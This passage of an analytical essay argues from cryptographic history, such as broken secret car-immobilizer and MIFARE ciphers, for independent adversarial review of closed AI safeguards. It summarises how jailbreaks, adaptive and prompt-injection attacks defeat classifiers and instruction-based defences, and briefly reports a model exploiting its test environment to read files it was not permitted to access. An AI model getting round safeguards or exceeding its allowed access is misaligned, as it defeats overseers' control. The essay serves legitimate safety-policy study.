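# Public Cryptanalysis of Secret Authentication Schemes as a Precedent for Independent Review of Closed AI Safeguards

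## The argument from precedent and the terms it uses

Cryptography is the science of protecting information by mathematical methods, whether to keep a message secret or to prove who sent it. Cryptographers expect designers to publish new schemes and other specialists to attack them before anyone relies on them. This search for weaknesses in a design is called cryptanalysis. Many companies, including makers of car keys and contactless cards, instead kept their designs secret. Outside researchers later worked out several of those designs and broke them, meaning they showed that the designs did not give the protection the makers had claimed.

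*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) discusses what people who build artificial intelligence might learn from this history about openness in AI at large. A narrower question is what the history might teach about the mechanisms that stop a commercial AI model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. Outsiders know little about how the leading companies build and test these mechanisms (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). If secret car-key designs fared badly because outsiders had not attacked them, perhaps secret AI safeguards will too, and independent experts should attack them before release. In December 2026 the White House said that AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

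### How a car key proves its identity

An authentication scheme is a procedure by which one device or person proves its identity to another, usually by showing that it holds a secret key. One example is a car's electronic immobilizer, which keeps the engine from starting unless the right key is near. European rules have required one in cars sold since 1995. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) describes its parts: a small chip in the plastic head of the key (the key fob), an antenna coil near the ignition, and a control unit.

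The chip could simply transmit a password, but then anyone with a radio receiver could record the password and replay it. Challenge and response avoids this. NIST, in its glossary entry *Challenge-Response Protocol*, calls the party that checks the "verifier" and the party that must prove itself the "claimant". The verifier sends a challenge, usually a random number. The claimant combines the challenge with its secret and sends back the result. Write *k* for the secret key, *c* for the challenge and *f* for the calculation that combines them. The response is then

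*r* = *f*(*k*, *c*).

When both sides hold the same key, the verifier computes *f*(*k*, *c*) itself and compares the result with *r*. The key is never sent over the air, and Packt's textbook chapter *Challenge-response protocols* stresses this advantage over a password. An old response does not help a thief, provided that each challenge is new and nobody can work out *k* from *r* and *c*.

In Megamos Crypto, the immobilizer scheme that Verdult and Garcia studied, the car and the key fob each prove to the other that they hold the same secret key. The car reads the fob's identifying number, then sends a random number and a short proof computed from that random number and the key. The fob checks the proof and, if it is correct, returns one of its own. The car's computer lets the engine start only if the fob's proof is also correct. Otherwise, it blocks the fuel injection and disables the spark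 plugs. Contactless cards that open doors or ticket gates can work the same way, with the reader in place of the car.

The calculation *f* usually contains a cipher, a procedure that uses a key to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it or produce the same output. The key is a number. A Megamos key is 96 bits long, meaning 96 zeros and ones, which allows 2⁹⁶ or about 8 × 10²⁸ possible keys, and each additional bit would double that count. Millions of cars can use the same cipher, with each car and its fob sharing their own key.

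A maker can keep two things secret, *f* and *k*. In a proprietary scheme the owner keeps both secret, as the manufacturer of Megamos Crypto did. That company says it has sold more than 100 million immobilizer chips, including Megamos. In a published scheme only the key is secret. NIST's *Entity Authentication Using Public Key Cryptography* (1997), a US government standard until 2015, publicly described two challenge-response protocols. AES, a cipher that cryptographers around the world have studied, is also public, and Verdult and Garcia noted that buyers could already get immobilizers that used it. Published schemes follow Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key. People in the field disparagingly call relying mainly on a hidden design "security by obscurity".

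### Closed models and their safeguards

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, explains that weights represent the strength of connections between the network's nodes and that training adjusts them repeatedly (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers let anyone download them, but the developer of a closed model keeps them on computers it controls. Customers send in a request, or prompt, and get back an answer.

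The developer of a closed model usually withholds much more than the weights. When Anthropic launched the closed models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it did not disclose their parameter counts, architecture, training data or training methods, as the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* noted.

A safeguard is any mechanism meant to stop a model from causing harm. Four kinds matter for the comparison with cryptography. Developers generally combine them because no single one is reliable.

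Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests. Developers write prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to respond properly to such prompts. Bengio and colleagues describe this process as a "cat and mouse" game, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the main model, that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead of Fable 5 and the user is told. The company had set the classifiers cautiously, so they also flagged harmless requests, but they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

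Access controls determine who may use which system. For example, Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

Monitoring means examining records of how a model is used. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to catch attacks that are spread over many requests and look harmless when each request is viewed alone.

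A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour or works only in special circumstances, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of behaviours and, at the extreme, lets the user treat the model as though it had no safeguards. The difference mattered commercially in June 2026, when a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed that a narrow jailbreak was the cause.

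### What outsiders can test, and when

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model, before or after release. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Others measure how well the safeguards work, often through red-teaming, in which people look for inputs that make the system fail. Still others examine the model's own conduct. For example, Anthropic reported that during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access.

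Testers can have black-box access, where they see only inputs and outputs, or white-box access, where they can also examine the internals. Any customer has black-box access once a model is on sale. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rest on public products and public information. Access before then depends on an arrangement with the developer and can begin while the safeguards are still in development. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it gave several early versions of its classifiers to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the testers found flaws both before and after release. CAISI has since changed its name, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing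 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

More often, developers seem to bring in outsiders shortly before launch. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the firm Trajectory Labs tested an earlier version of the safeguards, fitted to an older model, while the UK institute tested the final launch version. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards by the time the model returned from its withdrawal with a new classifier.

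A developer can also leave a tester out. The UK institute reportedly had no part in the pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1, a first for an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

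### Six premises

Set out in full, the argument from the cryptographic precedent runs as follows.

1. **Secrecy of a design does not last.** Sooner or later someone takes the product apart or the design leaks, and a maker who counted on secrecy loses that protection.
2. **Designs that only insiders had reviewed contained serious flaws, and outsiders found them.** The makers employed competent people, and those people still missed things.
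3. **Openness helps defenders at least as much as attackers.** Both sides learn from a published design or a published flaw, but defenders can use the knowledge to repair the product and to build the next one better.
4. **Outside reviewers can get the access and independence they need, and can tell failure from success.** They must be able to reach the mechanism, to report unwelcome results, and to recognise a break when they have one.
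5. **What they find can be reported and repaired.** Someone must receive the finding, and a remedy must exist.
6. **Nothing about weights or evaluations upsets the first five.** An AI safeguard may differ from a cipher in many ways, so long as none of the differences undoes the reasons for review.

The conclusion is that the safeguards of closed AI models should have independent adversarial review before deployment. "Independent" excludes the developer's own staff and, by the standard of Brundage and colleagues, anyone under commercial or political influence. "Adversarial" means the reviewers try to make the safeguard fail, not only read the developer's account of it. "Deployment" is when a system goes into use. For most purposes that is the public launch, though Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors examine a company's internal use of its models.

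The premises need different kinds of support. Historical cases can support or contradict the claims about what happened to secret designs and whether insiders missed what outsiders found. Whether openness favours defenders is harder to establish from these cases, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened under secrecy. Access and repair are practical conditions, and a review that nobody can carry out, or that leads to no remedy, has little value however well the history supports it. The analogy itself depends on the sixth premise, so someone could accept everything that cryptographers say about car keys and still reject the conclusion by rejecting that premise.

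The argument also depends on some premises more than others. Even if a company could keep a design secret for decades, an attacker might stumble on a serious flaw through ordinary use that the company's own staff had overlooked, so outside review would still be useful. The case for review "before deployment" depends mainly on the premise about repair. A flaw in a cipher is much harder to fix once the cipher is in millions of car keys than while it is still being designed. How far this applies to a model on its developer's own servers is a separate question.

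### A strong and a weak reading

People who cite the precedent can mean two different things. The strong reading is that a developer should publish the safeguard's mechanism, as the designers of AES published theirs, and let anyone attack it. The weak reading is that the developer may keep the mechanism confidential but should let independent experts examine it and report what they find.

Work in both computer security and AI supports the weak reading. Hall and colleagues defend openness as the better general policy, but say its principles do not require disclosure of "every last detail of a system". They treat openness as a way of reasoning about what to disclose and to whom. They also describe coordinated disclosure, which security researchers commonly use to handle flaws. The finder tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. Brundage and colleagues allow for more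 confidentiality. They argue that many details of AI safety and security are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret, so publication alone cannot give outsiders well-founded trust. They propose auditors with deep access to non-public information, who would give a full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version.

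The requirement to "publish the mechanism" is also less clear for AI than for ciphers. A cipher is a short specification that a competent engineer can implement. An AI developer could describe how its classifiers work with or without releasing their weights. With refusal training, the mechanism is part of the model, so publishing it completely would mean releasing the model. An advocate of the strong reading therefore has to choose how much disclosure to ask for.

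Under the strong reading, attackers see everything that defenders see, so the argument depends heavily on whether openness helps defenders as much as it helps attackers. Under the weak reading, attackers see far less, and the argument depends more on how much the developer lets reviewers see, who pays them, and whether they may publish a bad result. The conclusion as worded requires only the weak reading, but most of the cryptographic successes that people cite in its favour, especially AES, are examples of the strong one.

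## Secret designs and secret keys

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will learn how their systems work. The argument's first premise, that a design will not stay secret, comes from this assumption. The reasons for the assumption apply better to a car key than to an AI model on its developer's computers.

### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and open design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. In the English version given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), it requires that the system work without being kept secret and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". By secrecy Kerckhoffs meant hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines, and he expressly excluded the key. The French army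 at the time used a codebook that, in practice, only commanders-in-chief could use, because if many officers carried it, the enemy could capture a copy in any engagement without anyone turning traitor.

In 1949, Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, turned the rule into a mathematical assumption. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which Shannon called "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". Some objected that codebreakers often do not know which cipher they face. Shannon replied that the choice of cipher can be treated as part of the key, so the security added by hiding a design can be measured in bits. If the enemy knows that a message uses one of three ciphers, the uncertainty at most triples the work, which is equivalent to about 1.6 extra bits of key. A thousand candidate designs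 would be equivalent to about ten bits. This calculation only works when the enemy can list the candidates, and Shannon conceded that nobody can do this for an entirely new system before discovering it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to computers under the name "open design". They wrote, "The design should not be secret" (page reproduced in Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles*, 2017). A mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine it without compromising it, and sceptical users can check that it suits their purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

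Neither Kerckhoffs's requirement nor Shannon's assumption obliges a designer to publish anything. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in a comment on the web page *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that Kerckhoffs said only that the system should still be secure if the enemy has a copy, not "publish everything" or "keep everything secret". But Kerckhoffs did favour openness as a policy. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

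Saltzer and Schroeder came closest to demanding publication, but they acknowledged in a footnote that not everyone accepted their principle, especially people used to military security. These people agreed that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but some would still hide the design because doing so may significantly increase the effort of breaking in and especially the risk of detection. In this tradition, then, secrecy is unacceptable as the main protection but allowed as an extra layer.

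### What hiding a design gains and costs

Hall and colleagues accept that obscurity can help and call the idea "in a technical sense *correct*". If an engineer builds a system with the best known protections and keeps its design secret, an attacker may have to work out the design before finding a weakness, so the attack takes more effort. Disclosing the design of a perfect system would make no difference, but nobody knows how to build one. The case against obscurity concerns what happens to imperfect systems over the years.

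A maker who relies on secrecy can overestimate the product's safety and may be less likely to repair its flaws. Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* that a hidden flaw is less likely to be fixed and more likely to be exploited. Their example was a weakness in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Attackers knew of the problem long before most defenders did, and Bellovin and Bush thought that this had probably delayed cryptographic protection for the system. In his essay *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Bruce Schneier recalls that software companies used to deny that bugs existed and did not bother to fix them until publication became routine. These are the judgements of experienced practitioners, and nobody has measured how much weaker secrecy made the products. They do suggest that an extra layer of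 secrecy is fairly harmless if the maker designs, tests and repairs the product as though the layer were not there.

The classic reasons for doubting that secrecy lasts concern things that many people hold. Officers carried the codebook, and millions of drivers carry a chip that anyone can take apart. A closed model, by contrast, stays on its developer's computers. The historical record also cannot show that secrecy always fails, because nobody can count the designs that have stayed secret.

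A hidden model can also become known in other ways. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, pointed out that an insider could leak one and that outsiders can build a rough substitute from its answers. Attacks that work on the substitute often work on the original too, because different models share many errors. This supports a weaker premise, that a maker cannot count on secrecy lasting. That premise is enough for Kerckhoffs's principle, which is advice about what designers should plan for, not a prediction of when a secret will get out.

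### Why a key is the right thing to hide

Petitcolas concludes that every secret is a potential source of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. A key makes a good secret because it is small, random, different for each user, and replaceable, and its strength can be calculated.

A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes, the same as 16 typed characters, so a maker can protect it in one small chip. Because a machine picks the key at random, knowing the designer's habits does not help anyone guess it. Each car has its own key, so a thief who learns one can steal only that car.

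Part of Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this clause. Kerckhoffs thought it essential but warned armies not to rely on it too heavily, because changing keys on schedule is hard in a long campaign. Until the correspondents change the key, an enemy who has found it can read every new message immediately.

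The last property has no equivalent in a hidden design. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker who tries *R* of them per second needs at most

*T* = 2ⁿ / *R*

seconds to find it, and half that on average. At a billion guesses a second, a 48-bit key, a length that some proprietary schemes used, falls in about 2.8 × 10⁵ seconds, or a little over three days. A 128-bit key takes about 3.4 × 10²⁹ seconds, or 10²² years. A computer a thousand times faster would find the 48-bit key in under five minutes and would still need about 10¹⁹ years for the other.

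These figures are upper limits, because a flaw in the cipher may allow a quicker attack than trying every key. Cryptographers trust the 128-bit figure for a cipher such as AES because many people have looked for a shortcut and none has found one that makes an attack practical. Confidence in the figure therefore depends on public review of the design, even though the key stays secret.

### Looking for the key of an AI safeguard

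An AI developer also keeps secrets, some of which are a little like keys. The table below assesses the main examples on the same five properties.

| Secret | Small | Random | Different for each user | Replaceable | Strength can be counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weights | no | no | no | only by retraining | no |
| Classifier threshold | yes | no | not usually | yes | yes, but few values |
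| Hidden instructions | yes | no | not usually | yes | no |
| Training examples | no | no | no | only by retraining | no |
| User credentials | yes | if a machine generates them | yes | yes | if random |

Weights are the most closely guarded of these secrets, but an attacker does not have to guess them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial classifier from Sangfor with 1.7 billion weights, or about 27 billion bits at 16 bits each. A key that long would be extremely strong. However, a car thief needs the one response that the right key produces, while someone attacking a classifier can use any harmful request that it mistakes for a harmless one. There may be a great many such requests, and nobody knows how to count them.

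Many classifiers give each request a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold looks more promising as a secret key because the owner can change it in a moment, but it has few possible values. With three decimal places, a threshold between zero and one has about a thousand, or ten bits. The owner also cannot choose it at random, because a stricter setting blocks more harmless requests.

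An experiment in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows how little a threshold may matter. One of the seven safeguards tested was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probe scored the harmful one higher about 93% of the time. Yet it blocked none of the prompts that an informed attacker had adapted to it, because their scores fell in the range for harmless prompts. Moving the threshold to catch them would also have blocked harmless prompts.

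Developers also give the model hidden instructions on how to behave, placed ahead of the user's request. These are short and easy to rewrite, but developers write them in ordinary language for purposes that a stranger can guess. They may offer little protection even while they stay hidden. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested three defences that add instructions. It found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with the defences and without them.

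Training examples are harder to classify as design or key. Keeping them secret may hide which attacks a developer already knows about, but the developer cannot replace them without retraining the system. Hall and colleagues observe that in conventional security a system's design is usually distinct from the private data it handles. Training data help to determine what an AI system does, so they are both secret data and part of the design. The measures a developer optimises a system for raise a similar difficulty, because publishing them makes them easier to game, but a description of the system without them is badly incomplete. Hall and colleagues knew of no good analogue in security research, and the car-key cases do not rebut this reason for confidentiality.

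User credentials come closest to being a key. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a password as a secret string that authenticates a claimed identity, and a long random one has all five properties. Access controls like those Anthropic uses for Mythos can rely on such secrets. But a credential only identifies the user, so a model open to anyone needs a safeguard that evaluates whether each request is harmful. Access control therefore has a key in the cryptographic sense, unlike refusal training and classifiers.

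Perhaps a designer could add a secret key to a safeguard. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, allowed the defender of a machine-learning system to keep a small secret if it was easy to replace and nobody could extract it by querying the system. Random numbers newly chosen for each request can meet both conditions. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a safeguard that uses such numbers to alter several copies of a request, runs the model on each copy and takes a vote. It lowered the attackers' success rate only from 74% to 65%, and attackers did not need to guess the numbers to succeed.

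### A stolen classifier

Someone who knows the design of a published authentication scheme still does not have any customer's key, but a thief who copies the classifier protecting a closed model has everything the classifier's owner has. Shannon described the equivalent case in cryptography, a cipher with only one possible key, and concluded that such a system "has no secrecy", since the codebreaker and the legitimate receiver have the same information. The thief can also study the classifier in private, where the developer cannot monitor the work.

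The owner cannot make the classifier safe again by changing one value. Changing the threshold is not enough, for the reasons above, and the other values mean little separately, so the owner has to retrain the classifier. Retraining can be quick. Sangfor's classifier has gone through versions 0 to 6, and since April 2026 an automated process has delivered protection against 14 of 15 new threats within two months.

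Still, a new random key is unrelated to the old one, while a retrained classifier has probably learned from many of the same examples as its predecessor. Papernot found that even separately built models share many errors, so some of the thief's discoveries would likely work on the replacement. The replacement could also be weaker than the original. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attack success fell from 5.76% against Opus 4.8 to 2.72% against Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Part of Fable 5's advantage came from declining to answer more often. These figures are for whole models, not a retrained classifier, but they show that a newer version can be easier to attack.

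After a classifier is stolen, the owner of a hosted model can still suspend accounts, restrict access and watch traffic more closely, since none of these measures depends on the classifier. But the owner cannot restore the classifier to the strength it had before the theft. Theft of the main model's weights would be worse, because the thief could then run the model without any of these controls.

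### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Machine-learning researchers adopted Kerckhoffs's principle mainly as a rule for testing. Carlini and colleagues wrote about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err, such as an altered picture that an image classifier mislabels. They asked each designer of a defence to state a threat model, meaning the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attackers the defence is supposed to withstand. By default, they wrote, designers should assume that the attacker knows the defence completely. A defence that survives such an attacker should also survive an ignorant one, but the reverse does not follow, so they considered tests with attackers unaware of the defence "of very limited utility".

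Seven years later, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls testing with attacks adapted to the defence "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". But Nasr and colleagues found that many designers of defences for language models still tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence. They attacked 12 published defences, adapting each attack to the defence's design. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the instruction-based defences, attack success rose from as low as 1% on a fixed test to over 95%. In a separate competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

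Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources, so an ordinary user would not achieve the 90% rate. They defended this choice by comparison with cryptography, where an attack that takes a few days on a cluster of processors is quite different from one that needs more computation than present technology can deliver, a standard that a 48-bit key would also fail.

An attack on an AI safeguard can require far less work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's prompt injection figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A hundred guesses at a 128-bit key would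 have about a 3 × 10⁻³⁷ chance of success.

Some newer tests also suggest that attackers do not need to know the design. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), attackers saw only the result of each attempt and used it to revise the next. Defences that had looked strongest on fixed tests let through up to 50.0% of these attacks on a small open model. The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on closed models, though at much lower success rates. Campaigns of 50,000 attempts with fixed methods succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the model's answers reached 8.75% against Fable 5.1. For a model that anyone can query, keeping the design secret may therefore matter less than limiting how often an attacker can try again.

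Some defences hold up better against informed attackers. Among Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards, a separate classifier that screened requests and answers cut one informed attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the budget, so even this result depended heavily on the attack. The protected model was also old and had weak safety training.

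Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that applies fixed rules, outside the model, to the actions the model may take with its tools, rather than trying to recognise harmful text. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers used one small model and one hand-written attack, and left stronger automated attacks for later work. If the result holds, Progent would be the kind of mechanism Saltzer and Schroeder wanted, one that outsiders can inspect and that still works afterwards. Such rules can prevent an unauthorised payment or a deleted file, but they cannot stop a chatbot from giving a dangerous answer in plain text, so developers still rely on refusal training and classifiers for that.

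## What outsiders found in secret schemes and in public candidates

The second premise is that outsiders who examined secret designs found serious flaws that competent insiders had missed. Most of the evidence comes from contactless cards, car keys and police radios. But researchers break published schemes too, so a list of broken secret ones proves little unless compared with the record of designs published before anyone relied on them.

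### MIFARE Classic

Philips introduced the MIFARE family of contactless cards in 1995. By 2008 NXP, the successor to its chip business, had sold more than a billion MIFARE Classic chips, which were used in office door cards and London's Oyster fare card. Their cipher, CRYPTO1, was secret and used 48-bit keys. There is no public record of an earlier review of the cipher by anyone outside the company.

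*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, by Nohl, Evans and colleagues, showed that an attacker could afford to work out a cipher from the silicon alone, which chipmakers had tended to think would be too expensive. The team used an ordinary optical microscope and software that recognised repeated circuits in the photographs, and they found nothing on the chip meant to obstruct them.

Hiding the MIFARE Classic's cipher gave real protection against a key search, but nearly all of that protection was lost once the design was known. *A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic* (de Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia, 2008) gives figures for both cases. An attacker who did not know the cipher could only try keys on a real card, at about five milliseconds each, and would need 44,627 years to try them all. With the cipher known, the attacker could search on their own machines in about an hour,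 using $17,000 of hardware. Nohl and colleagues estimated under 50 minutes for an array of 64 programmable chips, or some 94 billion keys a second.

The 48-bit key was probably deliberate. It looks like a way to save money that secrecy made easier to accept. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine in 1998 that could search 56-bit keys, so anyone at NXP could have worked out that 48-bit keys were searchable too. CRYPTO1 took up about 400 logic gates, compared with 3,400 for the smallest known version of AES, and chips with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much.

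The design of the random number generator was a mistake. Challenge-response authentication depends on a fresh challenge each time. The card's challenges were 32 bits long but could take only 65,535 values, and the generator ran through all of them every 0.6 seconds. It also restarted from the same value whenever the card powered up. This reset made the card weaker, and Nohl and colleagues pointed out that it served no purpose and required extra circuitry.

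De Koning Gans and colleagues independently noticed the weak generator when challenges they collected from a card repeated within an hour. They used the flaw to read and alter data on cards without knowing how CRYPTO1 worked. This is strong evidence for the premise because the fault was serious, insiders had apparently missed it, and an outsider could find it while the cipher was still secret.

The attacks then became much easier. Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* reports that its researchers could compute a key within a second from a little data recorded from a genuine card reader. They had told NXP before publishing, and NXP failed in court to stop a later paper. Because the cipher was part of the chip, operators had to replace cards to get rid of it, and Transport for London was issuing Oyster cards with a different chip by 2010. NXP and other makers also sold MIFARE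 Classic cards with better random numbers. In 2015 Meijer and Verdult, in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*, recovered keys from those too by exploiting the cipher itself. MIFARE Classic was still the most widely deployed contactless card in the world seven years after the first break.

### Four car immobilisers

Verdult and Garcia list four widely used immobiliser systems with proprietary ciphers, and researchers have broken all four. In the table, the figures for DST come from *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device* (Bono, Green and colleagues, 2005), those for KeeLoq from *A Practical Attack on KeeLoq* (Indesteege, Keller and colleagues, 2008) and those for Hitag2 from *Gone in 360 Seconds* (Verdult, Garcia and Balasch, 2012). The Megamos figures come from Verdult and Garcia and from *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and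 Ege).

| Scheme and maker | In use since | Scale | Key length | Practical attack published | Cost of finding a key at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DST, Texas Instruments | 1990s | Millions of car keys and petrol-payment tags | 40 bits | 2005 | Under an hour on 16 programmable chips |
| KeeLoq, Microchip | 1990s | Reportedly several large carmakers | 64 bits | 2008 | About two days on €10,000 of computers |
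| Hitag2, NXP | 1996 | More than 200 models from 34 makes | 48 bits | 2012 | Under six minutes with ordinary hardware |
| Megamos Crypto, EM Microelectronic | 1998 or earlier | Part of over 100 million chips sold | 96 bits | 2015 | Two days on a specialised computer, or minutes on a laptop for badly chosen keys |

There is no public record of who reviewed the ciphers inside these companies, or how thoroughly. Outsiders could sometimes obtain the ciphers without a laboratory. Researchers reconstructed DST from a rough published outline and the behaviour of the tags, and KeeLoq and Hitag2 became public after people reverse-engineered software. The makers kept their ciphers from independent researchers more effectively than from the car-key trade. Verdult and colleagues found the Megamos cipher in a programming tool sold to locksmiths, and several rival tools also contained it.

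As with MIFARE Classic, the short keys were deliberate. Texas Instruments could calculate for itself that a 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values. Megamos Crypto is better evidence that insiders missed things. The cipher's internal state held only 56 bits, so an attacker could search 2⁵⁶ states instead of all 2⁹⁶ possible keys. A carmaker comparing only key lengths would have ranked it well ahead of its rivals. The fob also had no random number generator, which left it open to replayed messages.

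The carmakers also made mistakes. Many of the keys that Verdult and Garcia recovered began with 32 zeros, perhaps for compatibility with older systems, and one car's key seemed to contain only 24 bits of variation, or about 17 million possibilities. Many fobs still had a publicly known default PIN or no write protection. An expert review of the cipher alone would have missed these faults, because they arose after the chipmaker delivered the chips.

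Verdult and Garcia told the Megamos manufacturer about their attacks in November 2012. A court case brought by Volkswagen helped delay the full paper until 2015. They understood that the industry had by then taken measures against the two attacks that relied on poor configuration. Stopping the attack on the cipher itself required a new cipher, and cars already on the road would keep the old one. They estimated that a better chip would cost at most a dollar more.

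DST took even longer. *Fast, Furious and Insecure* (Wouters, Marin and colleagues, 2019) showed that the Tesla Model S key fob still used DST's 40-bit cipher, well over a decade after it was broken. Despite that public break, Texas Instruments had released a successor, DST80, with an 80-bit key and another secret cipher, without having it independently reviewed. Wouters and colleagues recovered that cipher too, in *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems* (2020), and found that Kia and Hyundai had set keys with only 24 bits of randomness.

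### TETRA and the weakening of TEA1

TETRA, or Terrestrial Trunked Radio, is a European standard for two-way radio. Police forces, armies and emergency services in more than 100 countries use it, as do operators of railways, pipelines and power grids. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised it in 1995 and published most of the specification, but kept the ciphers and authentication algorithms secret for over 25 years, showing them only to approved parties who signed non-disclosure agreements. According to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023), only other members of the ETSI expert group that produced the algorithms had validated them.

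Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted the algorithms from a Motorola radio and published the first in-depth public analysis of TETRA. They reported five vulnerabilities and rated two critical. In one of the critical flaws, radios trusted the time broadcast by a base station without checking who had sent it, so an attacker with a false base station could make them reuse the bits that scramble a message, whichever cipher the network used. Anyone could have spotted this flaw in ETSI's public documents, but Meijer and colleagues speculated that the secrecy around TETRA had put researchers off looking. The proprietary equipment also made the flaw hard to confirm.

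TETRA's authentication also had what looks like an honest mistake. If a radio produced predictable random numbers, an impostor could complete the procedure without knowing the secret key. The specification contained no warning to manufacturers about how much depended on those numbers, and the Motorola radio that Meijer and colleagues tested derived them from its clock alone. They rated the flaw low in severity, but nobody could have noticed it without seeing the secret algorithms.

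Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, thanked the researchers for finding "three vulnerabilities that we weren't really aware of". He said this in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, published in July 2023. His remark is unusually direct support for outside review, since makers seldom admit in public what their own review missed.

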